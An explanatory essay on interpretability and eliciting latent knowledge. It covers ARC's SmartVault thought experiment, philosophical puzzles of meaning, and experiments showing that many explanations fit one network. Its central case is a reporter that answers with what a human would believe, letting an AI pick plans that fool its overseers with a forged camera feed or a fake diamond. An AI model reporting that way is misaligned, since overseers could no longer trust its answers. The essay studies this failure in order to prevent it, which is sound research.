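# Explanations of a neural network that agree on its training data but differ on novel inputs

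## One network and two explanations that fit it equally well

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. Training sets the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, so that the outputs are correct on a large collection of examples. Training doesn't label the values the network computes along the way, so people have to work out afterwards what they represent. An *explanation* describes how the network produces its outputs and what these internal values represent.

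People mostly want explanations for situations in which they cannot check a network's outputs themselves, and these are often new kinds of situations. A network's *training distribution* is the set of inputs it is trained on, together with how often each occurs. A *novel input* is of a kind not found in that distribution. Two explanations can match everything a network does on its training distribution and still imply different behavior on a novel input.

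### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the standard case of the problem. It was written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping powerful AI systems under human control. The SmartVault is an imaginary building that holds a diamond and has a vast array of sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera, but they cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI system operates them.

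The system is built around a *predictor*, an already trained network that takes in the camera's video so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Humans judge predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks through many action sequences for one whose predicted video gets a high rating. The humans don't need to understand the actions, because they judge only the predicted videos.

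The camera doesn't capture everything. Some action sequences end with a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with a corrupted camera, and the predicted video then looks as good as a video of a safe vault. Nothing in the search favors sequences that keep the diamond safe over those that only produce a good video. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently complex plan might defeat any set of sensors. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

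They propose looking inside the predictor instead. The predictor computes internal values, called its *latent state*, between its input and its output. Suppose it correctly forecasts that the video will show the diamond undisturbed because a thief is about to doctor the camera. Unless the forecast is right only by luck, the latent state must contain information about the doctoring. A *reporter* is a function that takes the latent state and a question, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and returns an answer. In the simplest design, it is a second output branch on the predictor and reuses all the computation that leads up to the predicted video.

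The reporter needs training too, and humans can supply correct answers only in easy cases. So the designers give control of the actuators to a weak AI whose plans people can follow completely from the video and the list of actions. It may sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that anyone would notice. The designers train the reporter on questions about these episodes and hope that it will also give true answers about episodes that no human can follow.

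### The direct translator and the human simulator

Whether the hope is sound depends on what the reporter learns to do with the latent state. To discuss this, Christiano and colleagues assume a simple kind of predictor that reasons with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, drawn as nodes, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the second depends directly on the first. Each node has a rule that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of the nodes pointing to it. Together, the rules determine the probability of every combination of values in the net.

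The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the actions and the second part of the video. It also has many others, which may represent anything from the voltage on a wire to the presence of a diamond. To make a forecast, the predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions to their given values, infers a joint probability distribution over the rest, and outputs what this implies for the second part of the video. The humans who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different nodes. They see the whole video and the actions, infer the probable values of their nodes, and answer each question from the nodes it concerns.

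The designers want the reporter to be a *direct translator*, which computes the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes and then answers as a human with those values would. For example, the human net might have one node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a node for every point in space, whose value represents what is at that point. The translator searches the points for the diamond, finds which of the human node's values covers that location, and sets the node to that value, without using what the video looks like.

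The *human simulator* takes only three things from the predictor: the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part. It then runs the human's own inference on them and answers with what a human would believe after seeing the same material. Christiano and colleagues describe the contrast as between what the human should believe and what the human would believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes training a language model under many different grades of oversight, still uses both terms in their original sense.

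Each reporter implies an explanation of the predictor. Anyone who accepts the translator's answers as what the predictor has computed is assuming that the values at certain nodes represent the diamond's location. Accepting the simulator's answers in the same way means assuming that a person would infer everything the predictor has computed about the diamond from the predicted video.

### Four situations

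Take the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and suppose that the predictor infers correctly what happens in each of four situations.

| What happens | What the predicted video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond on its pedestal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond out in view of the camera | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
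| A thief hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, in plain sight, and carries the diamond out | The photograph going up, its edges visible | No | No | Yes |
| A thief replaces the camera's signal with a flawless forgery and carries the diamond out | The diamond on its pedestal | No | Yes | No |

In the first three situations, a human who sees the video and the actions answers correctly, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The forged signal is a *separating input*, meaning that the two explanations imply different answers on it. It is missing from the training data because a human labeler would incorrectly answer "yes", which would raise the translator's loss.

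If training produces the human simulator, the vault is no safer than it would be without a reporter. A plan that forges the signal results in both a video that looks good and a reassuring answer, so the search can still select that plan.

Christiano and colleagues also give a version of the case in code, set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and that change by three fixed rules. Observers see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they infer objects from how these counts change. One kind of object has size 5 and moves diagonally, another has size 4 and stays still, and catch-all categories cover whatever puzzles the observers. The predictor works with the cells themselves. Its latent state is a probability distribution over the complete histories of the grid that are consistent with the counts so far.

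Every question has the form "What is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?" Write P(w) for the probability that the predictor gives to a history w. Let C(w) be 1 if w contains the object's cell pattern at that place and time, and 0 if it does not. Let obs(w) be the counts that w would produce, and H(obs(w)) the probability that a human who saw those counts would give to the object being there. Summing over all histories,

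translator's answer = Σ P(w) · C(w)

simulator's answer = Σ P(w) · H(obs(w))

The simulator's answer depends on the history only through the counts, so two histories that produce the same counts contribute to it in the same way, even if their cells differ. The translator's answer can depend on those differences. The two answers are the same whenever H(obs(w)) equals C(w) for every history w with nonzero probability, that is, whenever the counts are enough for a human to be certain and right. This condition holds for every input in a training set of questions that humans answer confidently and correctly.

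Christiano and colleagues concede that real networks do not carry out tidy inference on a Bayes net and may mix heuristics, deduction and methods that nobody has thought of. But they want a way of training reporters that works however the predictor reasons, so a single coherent case in which a method could fail is enough to reject it. They also do not expect messier internals to make an honest reporter easier to train, though this is a judgment and does not follow from their standard. The case does not show how often training on a real network would produce a human simulator.

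The translator is another weak spot. When ARC announced the report, it named learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. In the Game of Life the mapping is a list of cell patterns, but Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot specify what the translating functions should do in general, or even say why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the human's net both predict well because they correspond to the same reality, and that a translation goes from one net to reality and from there to the other.

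They test the intuition on a case where the predictor tracks viruses but its human overseers blame influenza on miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill with influenza after a party, the right answer to "Was there miasma?" is yes, because something real produces the pattern that the overseers use the word to describe. If someone poisoned the guests, the same pattern arose by coincidence and the answer is no. But they would not count a failure on such a question against any training method, since the human notion of miasma is too vague to give clear answers. They restrict themselves to questions like the one about the diamond, where anyone who understood the situation would give the same answer.

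### One network, or several that behave alike

The SmartVault has a single predictor with fixed weights, and the two explanations differ on what goes on inside it. A better-known problem in machine learning concerns separate networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports on image classifiers trained by the same procedure, differing only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training such as the initial weights. They scored alike on ordinary test images, but their performance differed substantially on stress tests with corrupted images. This difference is visible in the networks' behavior without any interpretation, and the question is which network the training procedure will happen to produce.

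ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the SmartVault report, distinguishes two ways to explain why a predictor shows a diamond staying in place from frame to frame. The first is that training fitted the predictor to a world in which diamonds stay put. The second ignores where the weights came from and describes how this particular computation produces this pattern on these inputs. One predictor might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist, while another might simulate light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Both would predict the same steady picture, so the second kind of explanation, which is the relevant one here, has to identify which mechanism the predictor uses. ARC acknowledges that it does not yet have an adequate notion of "explanation" and names finding one as a research goal.

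Such rival explanations occur in practice as well as in thought experiments. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines small trained networks using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network runs. It calls a method *identifiable* if only one explanation meets the method's standards for validity. The methods it studied were not identifiable. The experiments found many different circuits (sets of components) in a single network that each reproduced the network's behavior perfectly, and any one circuit had several valid interpretations. The methods therefore could not uniquely determine where the computation took place or what it was.

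Both problems arise in the SmartVault, and they are easy to confuse. The reporter is also a product of training, so two possible reporters with equal loss are in the same position as two image classifiers with equal test scores. The reporters' case is harder because they have to be right about what one particular predictor has inferred, rather than about an image, and nobody has a list of those inferences to grade them against.

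### Different outputs, or only different meanings

Disputes between explanations of one fixed network are much easier to settle when the explanations predict different outputs. Suppose a network that predicts video frames was trained only on videos of a diamond on quiet nights. One explanation is that it represents the diamond as an object that stays where it is unless something moves it. Another is that it copies the last frame forward. Both fit every training video, but they predict different forecasts for a night on which a thief lifts the diamond in front of the camera. If the network represents objects, its forecast should show an empty pedestal once the thief has gone, whereas if it copies frames, the forecast should still show the diamond. Running the network once on that video is enough to refute at least one of the explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns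 that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. When they diverge about outputs, they can be tested on an input where they disagree, though someone has to think of that input before the network encounters it in use.

The translator and the simulator cannot be told apart in this way, because both read the latent state without altering the predictor. The predicted video is therefore the same on every input, whichever of them gives the right account of the predictor. When given the forged signal, the predictor returns a diamond on a pedestal. Someone who trusts the translator will say that the predictor has inferred a forgery and worked out what it will show. Someone who trusts the simulator would also expect to see the diamond, because the simulator answers "yes".

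The two reporters return "no" and "yes" on this input, so running them shows that they disagree but not which one is correct. Someone would have to know what happened to the diamond to settle that, and the case stipulates a theft that no human could detect from the video and the actions. A person with another source of knowledge about the vault could label such inputs, so Christiano and colleagues first try richer training data. They then turn to regularizers, which are penalties added in training to favor one kind of solution among equally accurate ones.

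### What it takes to say that a predictor "knows"

Calling the simulator's "yes" a failure implies that the predictor knew better, but "know" carries assumptions when applied to a network. Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of it and do not expect one before someone solves the problem. They instead offer informal criteria for when a system gives an answer A despite knowing that another answer, A′, was better.

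Some of the criteria concern the question, which must be plainly about something in the world, such as where the diamond is. That thing must have observable effects that humans roughly understand. A and A′ must be far apart, so two slightly different estimates of a quantity would not qualify. The system must also have command of the relevant language, meaning that it can predict what people would say about diamonds and rooms, including in hypothetical cases, and that it answers correctly wherever humans can judge.

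The other criteria concern the computation. The fact must matter for the network's training task. Some feature of the computation must be robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation must be a cause of the network's low loss. On the particular input, the output must be a much better fit for a world in which A′ is right than for one in which A is right, and that same feature must be the reason.

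The forged signal easily meets the criteria about the question, but it meets the last criterion less clearly. Once the forgery is in place, the video looks the same whether or not the thief takes the diamond, so the accuracy of the forecast depends on the forgery and hardly at all on where the diamond ends up. It is therefore safer to claim that the predictor knows the answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" One of the examples in *Eliciting latent knowledge* avoids this problem. In it, the thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the camera keeps working, and the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen because of the swap. If the reporter then answers "the diamond is still in the room", its answer contradicts the event that the forecast depends on.

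Christiano and colleagues do not present the criteria as necessary conditions, and they say they cannot test for them in an arbitrary network. They regard a case that clearly meets all the criteria as compelling evidence against a method of training reporters, and they leave the final decision to human judgment. They defend this by pointing out that every method proposed so far fails in cases where nobody would seriously doubt that the predictor knew the answer. The defense works for imagined predictors, because whoever invents the case also decides what the predictor computes. In a real network, someone would first have to find the feature that tracks the diamond, and the claim that a particular feature does so is itself an explanation that may have rivals.

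## Why agreement on the training data cannot decide between explanations

Once two explanations have matched every training example, more examples of the same kind won't separate them. The argument has three premises:

1. Both explanations give each training example the same probability.
2. An observation favors one explanation over another only if the observation is more probable under it.
3. The training examples are the only evidence.

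If all three premises hold, the evidence favors neither explanation. Anyone who still prefers one of them must rely on a prior assumption, for instance that simpler explanations are more often correct.

The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two competing explanations it takes the form

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

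The prior odds measure how much more credible one explanation is than the other before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds measure this afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. If the examples are independent, this ratio is the product of the ratios for the individual examples.

Take the network that forecasts video frames after training only on quiet nights. Suppose someone starts out thinking the network is four times as likely to represent the diamond as an object as to copy the last frame forward. The prior odds are 4 to 1, or a probability of 80% if these are the only candidates. The network then forecasts a million frames from quiet nights, and both explanations predict every forecast equally well. Each likelihood ratio is 1, so their product is 1 and the odds are still 4 to 1.

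Suppose the network now forecasts a frame from a night when a thief has taken the diamond in front of the camera. The object explanation gives a 0.99 probability that the forecast will show an empty pedestal, and the copying explanation gives 0.01. If the forecast shows an empty pedestal, the odds in favor of the object explanation rise by a factor of 99, to 396 to 1. If it still shows the diamond, they fall by the same factor, to about 1 to 25.

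Training data can still eliminate many explanations. If an explanation gives each example a probability of 0.9 and its rivals give 1, its odds against them fall by a factor of about 38,000 over a hundred examples. But the data leaves the odds unchanged among explanations that fit it equally well.

The equality has to be exact, because small differences add up. If every example favored one explanation by a ratio of 1.00001, a million examples would multiply its odds by about 22,000. Such differences can favor the wrong explanation. For example, when a labeler makes a mistake that most humans would make, the label favors the simulator over the translator.

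Interpretability researchers reject the third premise because they can also observe a network's internal values. But these values are only numbers, and they become evidence about what the network represents only when combined with a mapping that assigns meanings to them. The rival explanations disagree about this mapping.

### Grue and quus

Bayes' rule leaves the choice to the prior. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that logic alone cannot supply a good prior by ruling out contrived hypotheses. He fixed a future time t and called an object *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is green and therefore also grue. These observations fit "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well, but for an emerald first examined after t, the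 first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

Grue seems contrived because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replied with a companion word, *bleen*, for objects that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and to them "green" would seem contrived. Whether a hypothesis looks simple therefore depends on the vocabulary used to state it.

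Goodman's solution was to prefer *entrenched* predicates, those that people have often used in past generalizations. W. V. Quine, in "Natural Kinds" (1969), appealed instead to real similarities between things. In his view, green things form a kind and grue things don't, and natural selection has favored creatures whose sense of similarity fits the groupings that matter in nature.

Both replies work well against grue. They would also rule out a reporter that translates directly until 2030 and simulates humans from then on. They are much weaker against the ordinary human simulator. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "A person watching would believe that the diamond is on the pedestal" are both everyday statements with no arbitrary switch, and people have long made successful predictions with statements of both kinds.

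Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), moved the problem from future observations to what is already true of a person. He imagined someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and who now works out 68 + 57. She answers 125, but a skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are smaller than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, 5 is the answer that fits what she meant. All her past answers fit both functions. People can wait until t and look at the emeralds, but waiting doesn't help answer the skeptic, who asks for any fact about her that makes it true that she meant plus.

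One reply is that she was disposed to answer 125 if asked, so she meant plus. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to take in. He also objected that she is disposed to make mistakes, so a list of the answers she would give does not show which are correct by her own rule. He extended the second objection to machines. Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer intended, and the physical machine doesn't determine which program that was.

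The appeal to dispositions is in one respect stronger for a neural network, because the weights fix its output on every input. Anyone who wonders whether a network trained on small sums computes plus or quus can give it 68 and 57 and check the output. But the objection about mistakes is also stronger when the question is about latent states, because nobody designed a trained network's internal computation. Suppose that one internal value is high whenever the diamond is on its pedestal, and also when a thief has forged the camera's signal. The value might represent that the diamond is present, in which case it is wrong about the forgery, or that the pedestal looks occupied, in which case it is always right. A complete record of when the value is high fits both accounts.

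### Whether there is a fact of the matter

Kripke's skeptic concludes that no fact makes it true that a speaker meant plus. Quine had argued similarly in *Word and Object* (1960) that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no further fact to make one of them correct. If neural networks are like this, some questions about what a latent state represents have no answer for research to find.

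*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* takes a milder position and compares the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict a network's behavior or help people control it, and several incompatible explanations can do that equally well.

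The pragmatic view causes no difficulty as long as the competing explanations lead to the same practical decisions. But the two reporters give opposite answers about whether the diamond is in the vault, and one of those answers is true even if there is no fact about what the predictor's internal values mean. A designer who accepted the skeptical conclusion would still have to choose a reporter, and would have to base the choice on whether its answers are true, since there would be no fact about what the predictor "knows" for them to match. That standard is hard to apply when nobody can check the vault.

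### Making a teacher's answers true by choosing the dictionary

According to an argument based on mathematical logic, even a guarantee that the reporter translates honestly would not be enough. In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which assigns an object to each name and a set of objects to each predicate. A reporter's "dictionary" is an interpretation in this sense, because it determines which features of the predictor's latent state the words "diamond" and "pedestal" stand for. Training rewards the reporter for agreeing with the teacher, so it rewards any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true.

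Many dictionaries agree with all of the teacher's answers. Suppose training covers a thousand latent states and a single question, "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" A dictionary is then a list of the latent states that count as "yes". The teacher's answers determine which of the thousand training states belong on the list, but not whether any other state does. With ten further states, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to complete the list, all consistent with the teacher's answers.

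More questions and a penalty on complexity would rule out many of these dictionaries. A dictionary that translates the predictor's representation of eggs as "diamond" works only as long as diamonds and eggs appear and disappear together. But a reporter could also work out what the teacher would say first, and then construct an interpretation of the latent state that makes that answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation, and logicians have general methods for constructing one. Some consistent sets of sentences require infinitely many objects, which a finite network cannot supply, but a handful of answers about a vault do not.

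This reporter's answers are all true by its own dictionary, but they are the same answers the human simulator gives. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of either language can object to a bad translation. Here, feedback comes only from the teacher, not from the predictor. A penalty on computation might push the reporter to reuse one dictionary for many questions, but it would be hard to make it use a single dictionary for all of them.

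The argument shows that suitable dictionaries exist, but not that training would find the procedure that constructs them. That procedure looks like a roundabout way of doing what a human simulator does directly. One might identify the intended dictionary by following the predictor through training and recording when each internal feature first appears and which examples produced it. The idea comes from the philosophy of language, where some theories hold that a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to. This would help only if people can interpret the features as they form.

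### Mapping a network onto almost any algorithm

A dictionary of this kind is easy to build because it doesn't have to fit how the predictor works. Interpretability researchers often apply a stricter test that uses *interventions*, in which they change an internal value of the network and observe the effect on its output. Under a standard called *causal abstraction*, an algorithm explains a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding internal values in the network.

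*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this standard rules out. In one task, the network completes a sentence that introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then has Kristi giving something to someone. The right completion is "Juana". A candidate algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other person as the recipient. To test it, researchers run the network on one sentence, copy the activations (internal values) that supposedly hold this variable, and paste them into a run on another sentence. If the algorithm is right, the network should complete the other sentence as though the variable had the copied value. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that give the output the algorithm predicts.

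The variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-encodes a layer's activations into new coordinates and reserves some of these for each variable. Most earlier work allowed only linear maps, which here means rotations and reflections of the activations. Causal abstraction itself imposes no such limit, and Sutter and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens without it. It rests on five assumptions:

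- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs ever produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task on every input.

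Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the same task has an alignment map under which every swap has exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. The network would then count as an implementation of all these algorithms at once.

In the proof, the map can store a complete record of a layer's state in every coordinate, because countably many inputs produce only countably many states, whereas a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The coordinate reserved for a variable therefore always contains enough information to compute it. A swap then combines coordinates from different runs in a way that no ordinary run does. The map can decode that combination into any activations, including some that make the network give the output the algorithm requires.

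Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so the researchers trained maps on real networks. For the sentence task, they used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a flexible nonlinear map, the researchers reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights at every size. These untrained models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem occurs in practice even where the proof doesn't apply.

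In a second task, a small network decides whether two pairs of vectors match in the same way, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, accuracy for algorithms that compute these equalities fell in the third layer, which would normally suggest where the computation happens. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer.

The maps failed for one algorithm, which copies the first vector unchanged and does all the comparing at the end. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the network seems to retain the first vector. So although the theorem covers any algorithm, the maps that people can train today do not work for all of them.

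### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Rival explanations can arise even when only simple mappings are allowed. The experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* had this restriction and used networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

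The researchers counted explanations in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then listed every way to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistent with their activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, or 45,543 explanations in total. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms, looked for mappings from each algorithm to neurons that could implement it, and tested the mappings with swaps like those described above. They found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

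As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

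Some of the competing explanations differ only slightly. In another XOR network, the researchers list 24 readings of one circuit, two of which differ only in how they describe a single neuron. That neuron receives signals from a NAND gate, which is off only when both inputs are 1, and a NOR gate, which is on only when both inputs are 0. The neuron computes the OR of these signals in one reading and passes on the NAND signal in the other. The readings disagree only when NAND is off and NOR is on, which no input can cause because both inputs would have to be 1 and 0 at the same time. A researcher could tell the readings apart by forcing the two earlier neurons into that state. The circuit count doesn't include such a test, so stricter testing would merge or eliminate some of its 45,543 explanations. The 159 mappings had already passed an intervention test.

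XOR also has only four possible inputs, and training covered all of them. The explanations therefore agree about the output on every ordinary input and differ only about how the network produces it. The experiment is good evidence that current tests accept many accounts of one mechanism, but it provides little evidence about how often those accounts predict different outputs on novel inputs. The researchers also trained 100 networks with the four inputs in unequal proportions. Networks trained on more uneven proportions had more perfect circuits, but the number of mappings found from algorithms did not change significantly.

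Using a larger network doesn't obviously remove the problem. The researchers trained one to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched only its last few small layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run the exhaustive search on a large language model.

### What happens when the mapping is restricted

Requiring the alignment map to be linear blocks the theorem's proof. The proof depends on freely choosing which activations each recombined state decodes into, whereas a rotation decodes every combination by one fixed rule. Requiring linearity also changes the results for the Pythia models. On the sentence task, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only once the 410-million-parameter model had finished training, and until then their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn the intuition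 into a formal argument for linear maps. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too may learn part of the task.

A linear map also assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this sometimes fails, as with a language model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. If the relevant information is stored nonlinearly, a linear map can miss it or assign it to the wrong place. They advise deciding case by case whether to use a linear map, so the conclusions depend partly on a prior belief about how networks encode information, and not only on the interventions.

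Another option is to leave the map flexible and test it on material it hasn't seen. In the original sentence experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the researchers tested on names that did not appear in the training sentences, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The untrained model's earlier perfect scores apparently depended on the map learning particular names.

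This is the best evidence among these results that the problem can be partly solved, since a flexible map that only memorized its data failed on new data. But the experiment covers one model size and a simple algorithm with a single variable, and the researchers chose a kind of novelty, new names, that exposed the memorization. Two maps that both work on new names could still differ on another change that nobody tested.

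Restricting the mapping also does not guarantee that only one explanation remains. The circuit search in the XOR networks assigned each gate to a single neuron and split that neuron's activations into two values, yet it found thousands of explanations. The researchers note that letting gates span several neurons would have added more.

A restriction on reporters has to do more than exclude strange dictionaries. Banning reporters from building a new dictionary for each answer would rule out the reporter that makes its answers true after the fact. It would not rule out the human simulator, which needs no unusual reading of the latent state because everything it uses is available in the predictor's own inputs and outputs.

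## Explanations of real networks that failed beyond the data they were built on

The researchers who counted explanations of the XOR networks were looking for competing ones. More often, researchers find one explanation that fits their evidence, and its flaws appear only when someone collects different evidence. This has happened with a well-known language model, with small networks trained on brackets and computer code, and with networks that multiply permutations.

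### A neuron whose meaning changes with the dataset

A common way to interpret a neuron is to run the network on many inputs, pick out the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer.

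Researchers first ran a network on 164,246 questions from the website Quora. The questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of particular songs, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles or this way of phrasing a question. The researchers then ran the same network on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, where the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In a sample from online novels, the top sentences described characters taking out an object, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

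Other neurons, like neuron 221, showed different patterns on different datasets, with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four datasets. Annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 20 of 25 lists from neurons but in only 4 of 29 random draws, so the patterns were mostly real. However, lists from random directions had patterns about as often as lists from neurons (27 of 33), so finding a pattern is no evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent a concept.

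Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a point, with similar sentences close together. Each dataset occupies its own region, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the datasets apart. The sentence that scores highest in a given direction lies at the edge of its region, and the runners-up are often its neighbors. Because neighbors resemble each other, the top-scoring sentences in almost any direction share a theme, which depends on the region.

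The researchers tested this by comparing how close the top sentences were to each other with how close they were to their nearest neighbors. The overlap averaged 0.026 for lists with a pattern and 0.010 for lists without one. The difference was clear across the four datasets combined, but within two of them it could have been due to chance. Some of the patterns may also have come from the annotators, since the most generous annotator found nearly three times as many per list as the strictest.

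BERT does have some stable directions. The researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single dataset. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

Later work has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next word should behave more consistently, and it draws its examples from varied texts. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron fires strongly only in one kind of text. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) recommends confirming explanations on several datasets. It also notes that an explanation can correlate very well with a neuron's activity on a mixture of random inputs and the inputs that activate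 it most, yet still get a relatively low F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and misses.

### Simplified stand-ins that stop matching the network

An explanation of a whole mechanism usually leaves out some of what the network computes. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the omitted part matters on new inputs by building simplified versions of a network and comparing their predictions with the original's.

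The main network learned to complete strings of brackets, such as "([]{})", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. It was trained on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. Plots of the network's internal values suggested that the first layer works out how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses this depth to find the matching open bracket.

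The second layer finds the match through *attention*. It computes a vector called a query for the current position and a vector called a key for each position so far, and takes most information from the positions whose keys best fit the query. The researchers simplified this step in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged:

- They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which these vary most, and kept only the parts of each vector along those directions.
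- They sorted the same vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the center of its cluster.
- They put all the attention on the single best-fitting position, a change that requires no data.

The stand-in used only four of the network's original 32 dimensions, yet it made almost the same predictions as the network on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the network was still almost perfect, but the stand-in often gave different answers. Longer strings don't fully explain this gap, because it also appeared on new arrangements about as long as the familiar ones. A researcher who tested only familiar arrangements could reasonably have concluded that the four dimensions contained everything important.

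The simplified model often attended to a position an even number of places away from the correct one. One of the most prominent directions in the original vectors encodes whether the nesting depth is odd or even. The simplification kept this information but lost some of the finer information about depth, which explains the mistakes.

The researchers repeated the comparison on two other tasks, predicting the next character in Java code and translating simple instructions into sequences of commands.

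| Training task | New inputs | Original network's accuracy on them | Match between stand-in and original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | New arrangements | Almost perfect | Lower than on familiar arrangements |
| Brackets | Deeper nesting | About 75% | Lower than on familiar arrangements |
| Java code | JavaScript, PHP and Go | Comparison limited to correct predictions | Lower than on Java |
| Java code | Java with deeper nesting | Comparison limited to correct predictions | No discernible drop |
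| Instructions | A known verb in new combinations | About 99% | No discernible drop |
| Instructions | Longer sequences | About 60% | Small but consistent drop |

The drop on other programming languages varied widely between kinds of prediction. It was small for spaces and standard Java words, but much larger for names that had already appeared in the same piece of code. For those names, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on other languages. That component seems to copy earlier words, which requires it to attend to exactly the right place.

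The stand-ins based on training data mostly made the network look worse at generalizing than it was. The stand-in that put all the attention on one position, however, matched the network on new arrangements and was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting. Someone relying on it would have expected the network to succeed in cases where it failed. Before deployment, overestimating a network in this way is more dangerous than underestimating it.

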